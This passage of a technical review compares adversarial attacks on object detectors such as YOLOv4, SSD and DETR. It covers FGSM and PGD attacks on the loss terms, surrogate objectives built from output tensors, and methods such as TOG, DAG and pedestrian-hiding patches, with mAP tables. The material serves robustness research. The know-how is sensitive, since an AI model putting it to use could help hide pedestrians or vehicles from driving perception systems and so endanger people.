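|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 8.42 | 10.49 |
| KITTI | 4 | 3.20 | 3.15 | 13.88 | 16.85 |
| KITTI | 6 | 6.08 | 5.65 | 17.88 | 22.53 |
| KITTI | 8 | 10.44 | 9.65 | 22.04 | 27.31 |
| COCO subset | 2 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 7.42 | 7.49 |
| COCO subset | 4 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 9.40 | 9.74 |
| COCO subset | 6 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 10.54 | 10.97 |
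| COCO subset | 8 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 12.33 | 12.45 |

The step on the objectness loss did the most damage at every budget, but YOLOv4's mAP was still about 53 on both datasets at ε = 8.

With ten steps of PGD and ε = 8 on KITTI, the objectness attack lowered the mAP by 55.83 points, about twice as much as with FGSM. The localization attack lowered it by 10.66 points and the classification attack by 9.59, almost the same as after one step. On the COCO subset, the ten-step attacks lowered the mAP by 47.08 points for objectness, 3.24 for localization and 3.58 for classification.

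The abstract states that the objectness attack is "45.17% and 43.50% more effective" than attacks on the other losses. These figures are differences in mAP points between ten-step attacks at ε = 8 (55.83 − 10.66 on KITTI and 47.08 − 3.58 on the COCO subset), not relative increases. On KITTI, the objectness attack did about 5.2 times as much damage as the localization attack. With FGSM, the corresponding gaps are smaller, at 16.87 and 9.15 points.

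The gap may come from how the losses are defined. A gradient step that raises the objectness loss pushes objectness down for matched candidates and up for background candidates, so real objects can vanish and false ones can appear. Choi and Tian's example images show many false detections under this attack and far fewer under the other two. The classification and localization losses don't include background candidates, and raising them doesn't directly lower the objectness of a real object.

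This could also explain why the classification attack was so much weaker on YOLOv4 than on SSD, where the classification loss includes the background. It doesn't explain the localization results, because SSD's localization loss also ignores the background, yet ten steps on it nearly disabled the detector in Chen and colleagues' test. That may be partly because SSD's localization loss has no upper limit. The 1 − IoU term in YOLOv4's loss can't exceed 1, and its gradient vanishes once two boxes no longer overlap, leaving only the penalties for distance and proportions. The experiments also used different datasets and networks, so they can't isolate the effect of the loss formula.

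### How much the conflict costs

Even when the task gradients conflict, the linear approximation predicts that an FGSM step on the total loss raises that loss at least as much as a step on either part, because an FGSM step raises its own loss as much as the budget allows. In the three-pixel example, the total loss rose by 1.2ε with a step on the total, compared with 0.8ε for either single-task step. The conflict makes the increase smaller than it would be if the gradients agreed, but switching to a single-task step can't recover the difference.

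A step on one task's loss can produce a higher total loss than a step on the total loss only if the linear approximation fails over a distance of ε. But it can lower mAP more without producing a higher total loss, because mAP isn't a sum of task losses. With FGSM, Choi and Tian found that the objectness step lowered mAP more than the total-loss step. They don't report the losses on the attacked images, so it's unclear which explanation applies. With ten steps, the gap between the two attacks was at most one point.

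The evidence from training is mixed too. Choi and Tian extended Zhang and Wang's algorithm to choose among three images, one for each part of the loss, and also trained on the clean images. They used one-step attacks with ε = 4 for training and ten-step attacks on objectness with the same budget for testing:

| Training | mAP on KITTI | mAP on the COCO subset |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.43 | 22.17 |
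| Attacks on the total loss | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| Zhang and Wang's selection from two images | 36.13 | 33.26 |
| Attacks on objectness only | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Selection from three images | 42.26 | 34.77 |

Here the total loss did better than Zhang and Wang's selection on both datasets, the reverse of their own result on SSD. This may be because their method never attacks objectness, while the total loss includes it. On KITTI, training on objectness alone was clearly best, which Choi and Tian attribute to a more serious conflict between the other two tasks on that dataset. But the test attack also targeted objectness, so this model was tested on the same kind of attack it had trained on. It still had the highest mAP when the test attack used the total loss, at 48.83 compared with 40.65 for the model trained on that loss.

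*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduced Det-AdvProp, a training method that uses adversarial images to improve accuracy on clean images. Like Zhang and Wang's method, it takes one FGSM step on each task loss and keeps the image with the higher total loss. It then trains on both the clean and the adversarial image, with separate batch normalization statistics for each. After training, the detector keeps only the statistics for clean images. The budget is much smaller, usually ε = 1 on the 0–255 scale, and at that size several steps worked about as well as one.

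In tests on three sizes of the EfficientDet detector, selection gave the best mAP on clean COCO images and on images with noise, blur and other distortions. Its lead over attacks on the total loss was only 0.1 to 0.5 points. For the smallest size, clean mAP was 46.8 with standard training, 47.1 with total-loss attacks and 47.6 with selection. The results support the selection rule but give little evidence about attack strength, because none of these tests used adversarial images.

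In the Det-AdvProp experiments, training the same detector with Zhang and Wang's method at ε = 1 lowered the clean mAP to 45.3. Det-AdvProp chooses the image by the same rule, so its gain of 2.3 points must come from other differences, such as the separate statistics and the clean images.

### Clipped losses and class weights

Conflicts can also arise within one task. An image may contain many objects, and −log p has no upper limit, so one badly classified object can account for most of the loss. Chen, Kung and Chen's class-aware method addresses this by limiting each term to a maximum β:

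clipped loss = min(loss, β)

β is set to 6, the value of −log p when the correct class has a score of about 0.0025. Once a term exceeds β, its gradient is zero, and the attack works on the other terms.

Clipping has little effect on a single step from a clean image if the detector already recognizes the objects, because their losses are far below the limit of 6. A score of 0.9, for instance, gives a loss of about 0.1. Clipping has more effect in a repeated attack, where early steps may push one object's loss above the limit while the detector still recognizes the others. It can also affect a single step if the detector misses an object in the clean image, because without clipping the attack could use part of its budget to make that error worse.

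The method also gives each class in the image equal weight. It averages the losses over the matched anchors of each class, then averages over the classes:

L = (1/C) · Σ (average loss for class c)

where C is the number of classes in the image. Suppose nine matched anchors belong to pedestrians and one to a bicycle. An ordinary average gives each anchor a weight of 1/10. The class-aware loss gives the bicycle's anchor a weight of 1/2 and each pedestrian anchor 1/18, so the bicycle's anchor counts nine times as much as any pedestrian anchor. Unlike clipping, this changes even the first step of an attack from a clean image.

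With ten steps, the class-aware attack reduced the standard SSD's mAP on PASCAL VOC to 0.6, compared with 1.1 for Chen and colleagues' version of Zhang and Wang's attack. Both figures are near zero, so the difference has little practical meaning. The paper gives no one-step result for the class-aware attack.

Clipping has a clearer effect on training. Without clipping, a model trained on both task losses scored 26.6 under a one-step classification attack and 37.4 under a one-step localization attack. With both clipping limits at 6, it scored 30.0 and 39.7, but its clean mAP fell from 46.9 to 43.0. A limit of 2 for classification and 6 for localization raised the scores under attack to 32.5 and 40.3 and the clean mAP to 52.9. The limits therefore affect the balance between the tasks as well as extreme values.

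Class weighting helped more on COCO, where images contain more classes, than on PASCAL VOC. On COCO, the class-aware model scored 14.2 and 15.5 under ten-step attacks on the two task losses, compared with 13.0 and 13.4 for a fast version of Zhang and Wang's training. On PASCAL VOC, a version that clipped each object's loss but didn't weight the classes did slightly better than the class-aware one.

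### Later work on SSD and YOLOv8

Dong and colleagues studied another conflict, between learning from clean images and learning from adversarial ones. They trained an SSD with Zhang and Wang's method, then trained it briefly on a batch of one kind and measured the loss on a batch of the other. The loss went up for most images. Their detector, RobustDet, therefore includes a small network that estimates whether an image is adversarial and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly.

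On PASCAL VOC, RobustDet scored 75.4 on clean images, close to the 77.5 of a standard SSD. It scored 41.5 under attacks on the classification loss and 45.2 under attacks on the localization loss. Dong and colleagues compare these three scores with the 48.0, 29.1 and 31.9 that Zhang and Wang reported for selection. Dong and colleagues copied those figures from the earlier paper rather than running the same attacks on both models, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the tests. They also found that attacks raised the classification loss much more than the localization loss, and concluded that classification is the weaker task, but the two losses have different units, so the increases are not directly comparable.

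Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) attacked YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, through its full training loss. They trained it on images from a small robot car that sends camera frames to a server, which runs the detector and returns steering commands. At the largest budget, FGSM reduced precision from 0.73 to 0.38 and recall from 0.68 to 0.46. Ten-step PGD reduced them to 0.22 and 0.15. In their example frame, FGSM made the detector miss vehicles but left most of the remaining boxes in place. PGD made it miss several vehicles and traffic lights and also produced false detections.

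The study gives its largest budget as ε = 0.04 and equates it with 8/255, but 0.04 is 10.2/255, so the attack may have been about a quarter stronger than 8/255 implies. The study doesn't attack the parts of the loss separately, so it can't show whether YOLOv8, whose class scores must also separate objects from background, has a single weak part comparable to objectness in YOLOv4.

In Al Islam and El-Wakeel's scenario, the attacker is inside the server and alters each frame before the detector receives it. Such an attacker would have to work without the annotations that the paper's test images have.

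## Objectives built from the detector's output tensors

An attacker without annotations or the loss code can still compute a scalar S from the detector's outputs and take an FGSM step that raises or lowers it. The weight of each output in S and the sign of the step determine which errors the attack tends to cause.

Most published objectives of this kind come from attacks that take many steps or that train a patch, a visible pattern that the attacker places on or near an object. A one-step attack can use the same formulas, but the success reported for the original attacks doesn't carry over to it.

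In the formulas below, oₖ is the objectness score of candidate k and pₖ is the score of its most likely class. The candidate's confidence is sₖ = oₖpₖ, or pₖ in detectors without an objectness score.

### The whole tensor

The simplest objective adds up every number in the output tensor:

S = F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₘ

Summing the detector's m outputs, F₁ to Fₘ, gives each output a weight of 1 in the gradient. Taking the mean instead divides every weight by m, which leaves the FGSM step unchanged. The squared norm, S = F₁² + F₂² + … + Fₘ², gives output j a weight of 2Fⱼ, so outputs with larger magnitudes count for more.

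None of these formulas separates boxes from scores. In the decoded tensor of a recent YOLO model, the box values are in pixels and can reach several hundred, while the class scores lie between 0 and 1. If a small change to the image raises a box coordinate by half a pixel and lowers the box's score by 0.01, the sum still rises by 0.49. The squared norm makes the imbalance worse, because its derivative is 640 for a box centre coordinate of 320 and only 1.8 for a score of 0.9. When each box consists of a centre and a size, raising either objective mainly pushes the boxes right and down and enlarges them. This may reduce their overlap with the objects, but few attackers would choose it as a goal.

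Raising the squared norm of the raw tensor can strengthen correct predictions. Background candidates have strongly negative class logits. A logit of −7 (a score of about 0.001) has a weight of −14 in the gradient, and a logit of 2.2 (a score of 0.9) has a weight of 4.4. Raising the squared norm makes the first logit more negative and the second more positive, so both predictions become more certain. Lowering it pulls every logit towards zero, where the score is 0.5, and could fill the image with false objects.

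### Sums of confidences

An attacker can leave out the boxes and add up the confidences:

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

where n is the number of candidates. Each confidence has a weight of 1. In a detector with objectness, this means that oₖ has a weight of pₖ and pₖ has a weight of oₖ. The bush in the earlier street photograph had an objectness of 0.30 and a "person" score of 0.50, so a change in its objectness affects S more than an equal change in its class score.

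Lowering S makes objects vanish and raising it creates false ones, so the attacker has to choose a direction. With a training loss, the direction is already set, because the loss is computed against the correct answer and raising it moves the output away from that answer. A sum of confidences includes no correct answer to move away from. It is large for a crowded street and small for an empty road, and both values may be right. An attacker who wants pedestrians to vanish but keeps the plus sign from the standard FGSM formula will make the detector more confident about them.

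Even a step that changes S in the intended direction can correct some of the detector's errors. If the detector mistakes a bush for a pedestrian, lowering S may remove this false detection along with the correct ones. If it has missed a pedestrian, raising S may make it detect them.

The sum also doesn't account for NMS. A large object often has many near-duplicate candidate boxes, while a small one has only a few. Large objects therefore have more influence on the step, even though NMS would leave one box for each object.

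An attacker can give the classes different weights. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) describes a patch attack that uses a weighted sum of category scores to hide pedestrians from a detector. It treats "background" as a special category, so making an object disappear is a kind of misclassification. To attack localization, the same work uses a weighted sum of the box offsets, the corrections that the detector applies to its preset boxes. This sum also doesn't indicate which direction increases the error, but the choice of direction matters less here because moving an accurate box either way makes it worse.

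### Probability, logarithm or logit

To hide an object that has a single candidate, an attacker could lower the candidate's score p, the logarithm of p, or the logit z from which the detector computes p. For a detector with sigmoid scores, all three lead to the same FGSM step. If h is an increasing function with a positive slope, the chain rule gives

∇ₓh(S) = h′(S) · ∇ₓS

The slope h′(S) multiplies the gradient at every pixel by the same positive number, so it doesn't change any sign. For a score of 0.9, the gradient of p is 0.09 times the gradient of z, and the gradient of log p is 0.1 times the gradient of z. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so neither factor affects the perturbation unless the gradient has been rounded to zero.

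With softmax scores, lowering p or log p still gives the same step, but lowering the logit of the same class may give a different one, because the score also depends on the logits of the other classes. For example, the "person" score can fall because the "background" logit rises, and an objective that contains only the "person" logit does not account for that effect.

When the attacker sums an objective over several candidates, each candidate has its own factor, and the factors no longer cancel. The table gives the weight each objective puts on the logit of a sigmoid score. The last row is the term that training losses commonly use for a candidate that should contain no object.

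| Quantity to add up and lower | Weight on the logit | Weight at p = 0.90 | Weight at p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| log p | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −log(1 − p) | p | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Suppose the first candidate, with a score of 0.90, is a pedestrian and the second, with a score of 0.15, is a bush. For one pixel value, the gradient of the pedestrian's logit is 0.4 and that of the bush's logit is −0.3. The sum of the logits then has a gradient of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so an attacker who lowers this sum changes the pixel by −ε. The sum of −log(1 − p) has a gradient of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.32, so the pixel again changes by −ε. But the sum of log p has a gradient of 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.85 × 0.3, or about −0.22, and the gradient of the sum of the probabilities is also slightly negative. An attacker who lowers either of these sums changes the pixel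 by +ε. This lowers the bush's logit but raises the pedestrian's, even though the detector would have discarded the bush anyway.

The logarithm of a score changes fastest when the score is small, so a sum of logarithms gives the most weight to candidates that are already weak. The term −log(1 − p) changes fastest when the score p is high, which suits an attacker who wants detected objects to vanish.

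### The highest confidence

Instead of adding the confidences, the attacker can take the largest:

S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

When the objective is the maximum confidence, only one candidate has any weight, so the single-candidate equivalence applies again. With sigmoid scores, the attacker can lower the confidence or its logarithm with the same result. The attacker lowers the maximum to try to make an object vanish. Raising it is rarely useful, because the highest confidence usually belongs to an object that the detector already reports.

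Patch attacks on person detectors often use this objective. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the losses of earlier patch attacks. In tests of AdvPatch, one of the first such attacks, the maximum objectness worked better as a loss than the maximum class score or the maximum product of the two. Several later attacks also use only objectness, including T-SEA, the paper's baseline.

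A patch attack updates its pattern many times, so once the strongest candidate's score falls below another's, the next update targets the new maximum. A single FGSM step targets only the initial maximum. It may also lower the scores of near-duplicate candidates for the same object, because they depend on much the same image features, but the objective does not ensure this. If the photograph shows a pedestrian and a bicycle, the lower-scoring of the two has no influence on the step.

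### Selected candidates

Between the sum and the maximum lies a sum over a selected set A of candidates:

S = sum of sₖ over all k in A

The confidences in A have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. The attacker chooses A from the clean image and holds it fixed while computing the gradient.

The attacker can select all candidates whose confidence exceeds a threshold. This removes most of the background and keeps near-copies that could replace the strongest box. If the attacker uses the detector's own threshold, the step may raise candidates that were just below it to above it. A lower selection threshold also covers these candidates.

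The attacker can also select candidates by position. To hide one pedestrian, the attacker could define A as all candidates whose IoU with that pedestrian's box is above 0.5. The objective would then lower their "person" scores but not include the bicycle, so the step may make the bicycle easier or harder to detect. To create a false pedestrian on an empty road, the attacker can select candidates at the chosen spot and raise their "person" scores.

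Some patch attacks use the boxes only to select a candidate. According to Cao and colleagues, DePatch ranks candidates by a weighted sum of objectness and IoU, then lowers only the objectness of the top one. The IoU affects which candidate is chosen, but the box coordinates have no weight in the loss.

### Class margins and Dense Adversary Generation

To make the detector give an object the wrong label, the attacker can compare two class scores of the same candidate. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, do this in Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an iterative attack that they test on Faster R-CNN. DAG works on the regions that the detector's first stage proposes. Each selected region n has a correct class lₙ, and the attack assigns it a wrong class l′ₙ. It shuffles the classes at random once per image, so two pedestrians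 in the same photograph receive the same wrong label. The objective is

S = sum of [zₙ(lₙ) − zₙ(l′ₙ)] over all selected regions

where zₙ(c) is the logit of class c for region n. The attack lowers S. The correct class's logit has a weight of 1, the wrong class's logit has a weight of −1, and all other logits and the box values have a weight of 0. For softmax scores, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so S falls when the wrong class gains on the correct one.

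Choosing the regions is harder than choosing the labels. After the image changes, the first stage proposes new regions, and the second stage may still classify these correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raise the overlap limit of the NMS after the first stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which increases the average number of regions per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Most possible new boxes are then within a few pixels of a region the attack already covers. From these regions, DAG keeps those with an IoU above 0.1 with an annotated object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class. Denser sets of regions made the attack stronger.

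DAG excludes background-only regions from its objective, so it doesn't optimize for creating objects there. It also takes the correct classes from annotations, so an attacker without annotations would have to use pseudo-labels instead.

DAG repeats its update for up to 150 iterations and drops each region from the sum once the detector misclassifies it. On PASCAL VOC 2007, it lowered the mAP of four Faster R-CNN models from 58.70–72.07 to 1.95–5.92. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, the mAP stayed within half a point of its original value, so the damage came from the perturbations' pattern rather than their size.

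These results are weak evidence of how well a single step would work. DAG needed an average of 47 and 41 iterations on the two models for which Xie and colleagues report convergence. Each iteration scales the gradient so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and the other values change in proportion. An FGSM step with ε = 8 uses only the signs of the first gradient and changes every value by 16 times the largest change in DAG's first iteration. It also can't drop regions once they are misclassified, so it may use part of its perturbation budget on them.

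*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) writes the DAG objective with class confidences instead of logits, which changes the objective. If a region's "person" score is close to 1, the confidences barely respond to small changes in the logits, so the region has little influence on the gradient. In Xie and colleagues' formula, the region's logits keep their full weights.

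### Scores and boxes together

The DAG objective and the sums of confidences leave the boxes alone. An attacker who wants to disturb them as well needs a reference point. RAP, the attack on the region-proposal stage of two-stage detectors, sets wrong box values as a target. In Chow and colleagues' notation, it lowers

S = sum of [log oⱼ + (squared distance between box j and τ)]

over the foreground proposals, where τ stands for large offsets. The first term lowers the objectness of each proposal, and the second pulls its box towards the wrong values. The weight on each box value grows with its distance from τ. RAP is iterative too, and it needs access to the proposals, which one-stage detectors don't have.

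Cao and colleagues multiply the scores by the overlap instead. Their attack trains a patch that hides pedestrians from driving systems. Its loss treats the detector's predictions on the clean image as the true boxes and picks the largest pedestrian box B, on the grounds that this person is usually the closest to the car. It then takes the ten candidates with the highest product of objectness and "person" score, multiplies each product by the candidate's IoU with B, and lowers the maximum:

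S = max over the ten candidates of oₖ · pₖ · IoU(bₖ, B)

where bₖ is the candidate's box and pₖ its "person" score. During training, the attack averages this value over a batch of images.

Each factor's weight in the gradient is the product of the other two. For a candidate with an objectness of 0.8, a "person" score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.9, the product of all three is about 0.65, and the weights are 0.81 for the objectness and 0.72 for both the "person" score and the IoU. The gradient reaches the box coordinates through the IoU. The IoU also affects which candidate the loss selects. A candidate on another pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86 but an IoU of 0.1 with B has a product of only 0.09. A loss that lowers the highest confidence would target that second pedestrian, while Cao and colleagues' loss targets the first.

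Adding the terms doesn't link them in this way. Cao and colleagues criticize an earlier attack on aerial images for adding the highest IoU to the objectness, because the box with the highest IoU may have low objectness and so not hinder the attack.

In an ablation to see what each part of the loss contributes, they trained patches on YOLOv3 with four losses: IoU alone, class score times IoU, objectness times IoU, and the product of all three. The full product did best on all their measures, and IoU alone gave no benefit. In a separate pilot experiment, lowering only the IoU failed even on a single image. The IoU fell to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high enough for the detector to keep detecting the person.

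This is good evidence that an objective needs scores as well as boxes. The evidence for adding IoU to the scores is weaker, because all four losses include IoU. The IoU-only version chose its ten candidates at random, and most candidates in an image are far from the largest pedestrian, so this selection may partly explain its failure. Cao and colleagues compare the full method with T-SEA, which uses objectness alone. With patches trained on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, the mAP was 27.00 for their method and 53.39 for T-SEA. But their method also pads some training images to make pedestrians relatively smaller, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the loss.

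Each patch was trained for up to 1,000 passes through the training images. A single step from the clean image is less likely to benefit from the IoU factor. If the strongest candidate is also the source of B, its IoU with B is already 1, the maximum, so the overlap gives the step no reliable direction.

### Vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling in TOG

TOG, the family of attacks by Chow and colleagues, keeps the form of the training loss L but replaces the annotations with a list of detections O* that the attacker chooses. Its three main versions are designed to cause different failures.

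**Vanishing.** The list is empty, and the attack lowers L. YOLOv3's loss has the same three parts as YOLOv4's, and with an empty list only the background term of the objectness loss remains:

S = λ · sum of −log(1 − oₖ) over all candidates

where λ is a positive constant that doesn't affect the step. The attacker therefore needs no annotations, pseudo-labels or loss code, only the objectness scores. The weight on each objectness logit is proportional to oₖ, so confident candidates count most. Class scores and boxes have no weight.

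**Fabrication.** Chow and colleagues have published two versions of this attack. The original *TOG* paper sets O* to the detector's own prediction on the clean image and raises L. Background candidates with middling scores get larger weights than those with scores near zero. The step also lowers the objectness of real objects, but an object with an objectness of 0.9 has a weight of only 0.1 on its logit. The second paper needs no pseudo-labels because it raises the objectness loss for an empty list, which increases every objectness score, including those of real objects.

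In the second version, vanishing and fabrication use the same S with opposite signs, so their single steps from the same clean image are exact negatives of each other before clipping. If the vanishing step changes a pixel by −ε, the fabrication step changes it by +ε.

In a **mislabelling** attack, O* contains the detector's own boxes with wrong labels, and the attack lowers L. The wrong label can be the class with the second-highest score or the one with the lowest. The box terms help keep the boxes in place. As with other pseudo-labels, objects that the detector missed in the clean image count as background.

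The attacker can also edit the list object by object. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) applies TOG with the model's own predictions and makes one object vanish by deleting its box and label from the list. If the deleted object has an objectness of 0.9, its logit has a weight proportional to 0.9, compared with −0.1 for an equally confident object that stays in the list. Leaving aside the background and the balance between the loss terms, the gradient therefore concentrates on the deleted object.

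Chow and colleagues ran TOG for ten steps with ε = 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. These are the resulting mAP figures on PASCAL VOC:

| Detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, second-highest class | Mislabelling, lowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 |
| SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 |
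| SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 |

The best objective depends on the detector. Vanishing did the most damage to YOLOv3 with the larger Darknet53 network, but the mislabelling attacks did more on both SSD models. On SSD, a vanishing attack has to use the "background" class. All the figures are below 10 after ten steps, and the table doesn't show which objective would do best after one step.

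An objective may create false objects but not the ones an attacker wants. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) compares its own targeted attack with TOG, using universal perturbations, which must each work on many images. On 200 unseen COCO images, the new attack's average success rate on YOLOv5 was 78.8%, and TOG's was 0.9%. On Faster R-CNN, the rates were 42.6% and 22.5%. The gap is plausible because TOG's objective raises objectness without specifying a class, but the comparison comes from the developers of the competing attack.

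### General-purpose losses and transformer detectors

*Generalized Loss-Function-Based Attacks for Object Detection Models* (Datta and Walter, 2025) proposes two algorithms based on generalized loss functions. Generalized Targeted Object Attacks (GTOA) performs targeted attacks, and the Generalized Heuristic Object Suppression Technique (GHOST) makes detectors miss objects. Datta and Walter report that both are effective on various detectors and need only minimal adjustments for a new model.

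Any such loss has to rely on outputs that all detectors share, which in practice means boxes and class scores. Transformer detectors show why some adjustment is still necessary. DETR and its successors have no objectness score, so the objectness terms in TOG and in Cao and colleagues' loss have no direct counterpart. The original DETR has a "no object" class instead, and a vanishing attack can lower

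S = sum of −log pₖ(no object) over all predictions

The weight on each real class's logit equals that class's score, and the "no object" logit has a negative weight, so the step raises that logit. Many later models, including RT-DETR, have no "no object" class and give each real class its own sigmoid score p. For these models, the attacker can sum −log(1 − p) over all classes and predictions.

Because transformer detectors rarely produce near-duplicate predictions, a sum of confidences doesn't favour large objects as much as it does in YOLO. Lowering the confidence of only the strongest prediction is also more likely to remove an object, although another prediction could take its place. DAG's method of obtaining more regions by loosening NMS doesn't work because these detectors don't use NMS.

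Pseudo-labels still work in AFOG, an iterative attack that Yahn and colleagues tested on twelve transformer detectors and on convolutional ones. AFOG keeps the clean-image predictions with confidence above 0.5 and raises the sum of a box loss and a class loss computed against them. Its vanishing version, like TOG's, uses an empty list of labels. Its fabrication version differs from TOG's. It removes the 0.5 threshold, sets the score of every prediction in the longer list to 1, and lowers the loss, so that the detector reports weak predictions as confident detections.

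The sign is easy to get wrong here too. Yahn and colleagues add the gradient to the perturbation in their main formulas but subtract it in the pseudocode. Their class loss is the original prediction's score on the clean image minus its score on the attacked image. This difference grows as the detection weakens, so the attack has to add the gradient. Someone who implements the pseudocode with this loss would strengthen the detection instead.

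AFOG reduced the mAP of one transformer detector by a factor of 37.79. Part of its strength comes from a learned map that enlarges the perturbation in some areas of the image and shrinks it in others. A one-step attack can reuse AFOG's loss and pseudo-labels but not its map, because the map starts at 1 everywhere and changes as the attack proceeds, and FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount.

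Other attacks don't use the output tensors. AttentionFool, discussed by Yahn and colleagues, targets a transformer's attention mechanism, so it can't attack YOLO. Cao and colleagues computed their loss on older detectors and tested the resulting patches on RT-DETRv2. A patch trained on YOLOv2 reduced the mAP to 29.85, compared with 49.91 for T-SEA. This shows that the patch transfers to a transformer, but not how their objective would perform on a transformer's own outputs. Cao and colleagues leave an IoU-based loss for transformer detectors to future work.

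### The objectives compared

In the table, a minus means that the step lowers S and a plus means that it raises S.

| Objective | Weights | Step | Failure sought | Leaves out | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean of the tensor | Equal for all outputs | + or − | None in particular | Difference between boxes and scores | Simple formula |
| Squared norm of the tensor | Proportional to each output | + or − | None in particular | Difference between boxes and scores | Simple formula |
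| Sum of confidences | Equal for all confidences | −<br>+ | Vanishing<br>False objects | Boxes, NMS | Simple formula; weighted version in a patch attack |
| Highest confidence | 1 for one candidate | − | Vanishing | All other candidates | Patch attacks |
| Selected confidences | Equal within the selection | −<br>+ | Vanishing<br>False objects | Candidates outside the selection | Simple formula |
| Class margin (DAG) | 1 on the correct logit, −1 on a wrong one | − | Wrong labels | Boxes, background | Iterative attack, Xie and colleagues |
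| Scores times IoU | Product of the other two factors | − | Vanishing | All but one candidate | Patch attack, Cao and colleagues |
| TOG-vanishing | Objectness, on its own logit | − | Vanishing | Boxes, classes | Iterative attack, Chow and colleagues |
| TOG-fabrication, original version | Full loss with pseudo-labels | + | False objects | Objects missed in the clean image | Iterative attack, Chow and colleagues |
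| TOG-fabrication, second version | Objectness, on its own logit | + | False objects | Boxes, classes | Iterative attack, Chow and colleagues |
| TOG-mislabelling | Full loss with altered pseudo-labels | − | Wrong labels | Objects missed in the clean image | Iterative attack, Chow and colleagues |

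## How the objective can misdirect the step

An FGSM step moves its objective about as far as the budget allows, even if the objective has little to do with the detections the user sees. A badly built surrogate objective can therefore leave a vulnerable detector almost unharmed. The causes include the units of the box coordinates and a misread tensor, and most produce no error message.

### Four pixels and a change of units

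This constructed example has an image with four pixel values, x₁ to x₄, all at 0.5, and a budget of ε = 0.05 on the 0–1 scale. The detector has one candidate with two outputs, the horizontal centre u of its box, in pixels, and a score p:

u = 320 + 10(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄)

p = sigmoid(16x₁ − 16x₂ + 8x₃ + 8x₄ − 5.803)

On the clean image, u is 330 and p is 0.90. The detector drops the candidate if p falls below 0.5. An attacker who wants to hide the object could lower p alone or lower the sum of the whole output, u + p. The gradients are:

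| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| p | 1.44 | −1.44 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| u + p | 11.44 | 8.56 | −9.28 | 10.72 |
| u/640 + p | 1.46 | −1.42 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

On x₂ and x₃, the gradients of u and p have opposite signs, and the gradient of u is larger because u is in pixels. The steps have these results:

| Objective to lower | Pixel changes | Box centre after the step | Score after the step |
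|---|---|---|---|
| u + p | −, −, +, − | 328 | 0.90 |
| p | −, +, −, − | 330 | 0.45 |
| u/8 + p | −, +, +, − | 329 | 0.64 |
| u/640 + p | −, +, −, − | 330 | 0.45 |

Taking a step to lower u + p, where u is the box's horizontal position in pixels and p is its score, moves the box by 2 pixels without changing the score. If the box is 100 pixels wide, its IoU with the original box is still 0.96. A step that lowers p alone makes the object vanish. Lowering the sum also makes it vanish if the attacker first divides u by 640, which expresses the position as a fraction of the image width. Dividing u by 8, the width of a cell in a fine detection grid, gives a result in between. The choice of length unit alone can therefore determine whether an attacker judges this detector robust or vulnerable.

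The FGSM step on u + p worked as intended, lowering the sum by 2, while the step that hides the object lowers it by only 0.45. Repeating the step with PGD ends at the same image, because the gradient of p can't exceed 4 for any pixel (16 times the sigmoid's maximum slope of 0.25), so the gradient of u always determines the signs.

The coefficients make the effects on the score cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence in a real network. With a million pixel values, changing the units reverses the step only for values where the box and score gradients have opposite signs and the change alters which one is larger. The score would usually rise or fall somewhat.

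Even when box sizes are in pixels, a box term doesn't always favour shrinking the box over lowering the confidence. One example is the loss in *Attack Anything* (2024), which hides objects by changing the background around them. The loss has two terms, which it averages over the detections of each class and then over the classes. One is the confidence s, and the other is the confidence times the sum of the box's width and height, s(w + h). If w and h are in pixels, a box of 100 by 200 pixels with a confidence of 0.9 has a second term of 270. Shrinking the width by 2 pixels lowers that term by 1.8, while halving the confidence lowers it by 135. Multiplying by the confidence keeps the confidence important, but it also gives large boxes more influence than small ones. In pixels, the weight on this box's confidence is 1 from the first term and 300 from the second. With w and h as fractions of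 a 640-pixel image, the second weight is only 0.47, so how strongly the attack favours large objects depends on the units.

Loss terms on similar scales may not need balancing. *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (2020) adds a loss for YOLOv4, the highest object confidence in the image, to a loss for Faster R-CNN built from softmax probabilities. It reports a high success rate without tuning the weights of the two terms. Both are built from scores between 0 and 1, so neither is larger simply because of its units, as a term measured in pixels can be.

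### A published attack on the whole output

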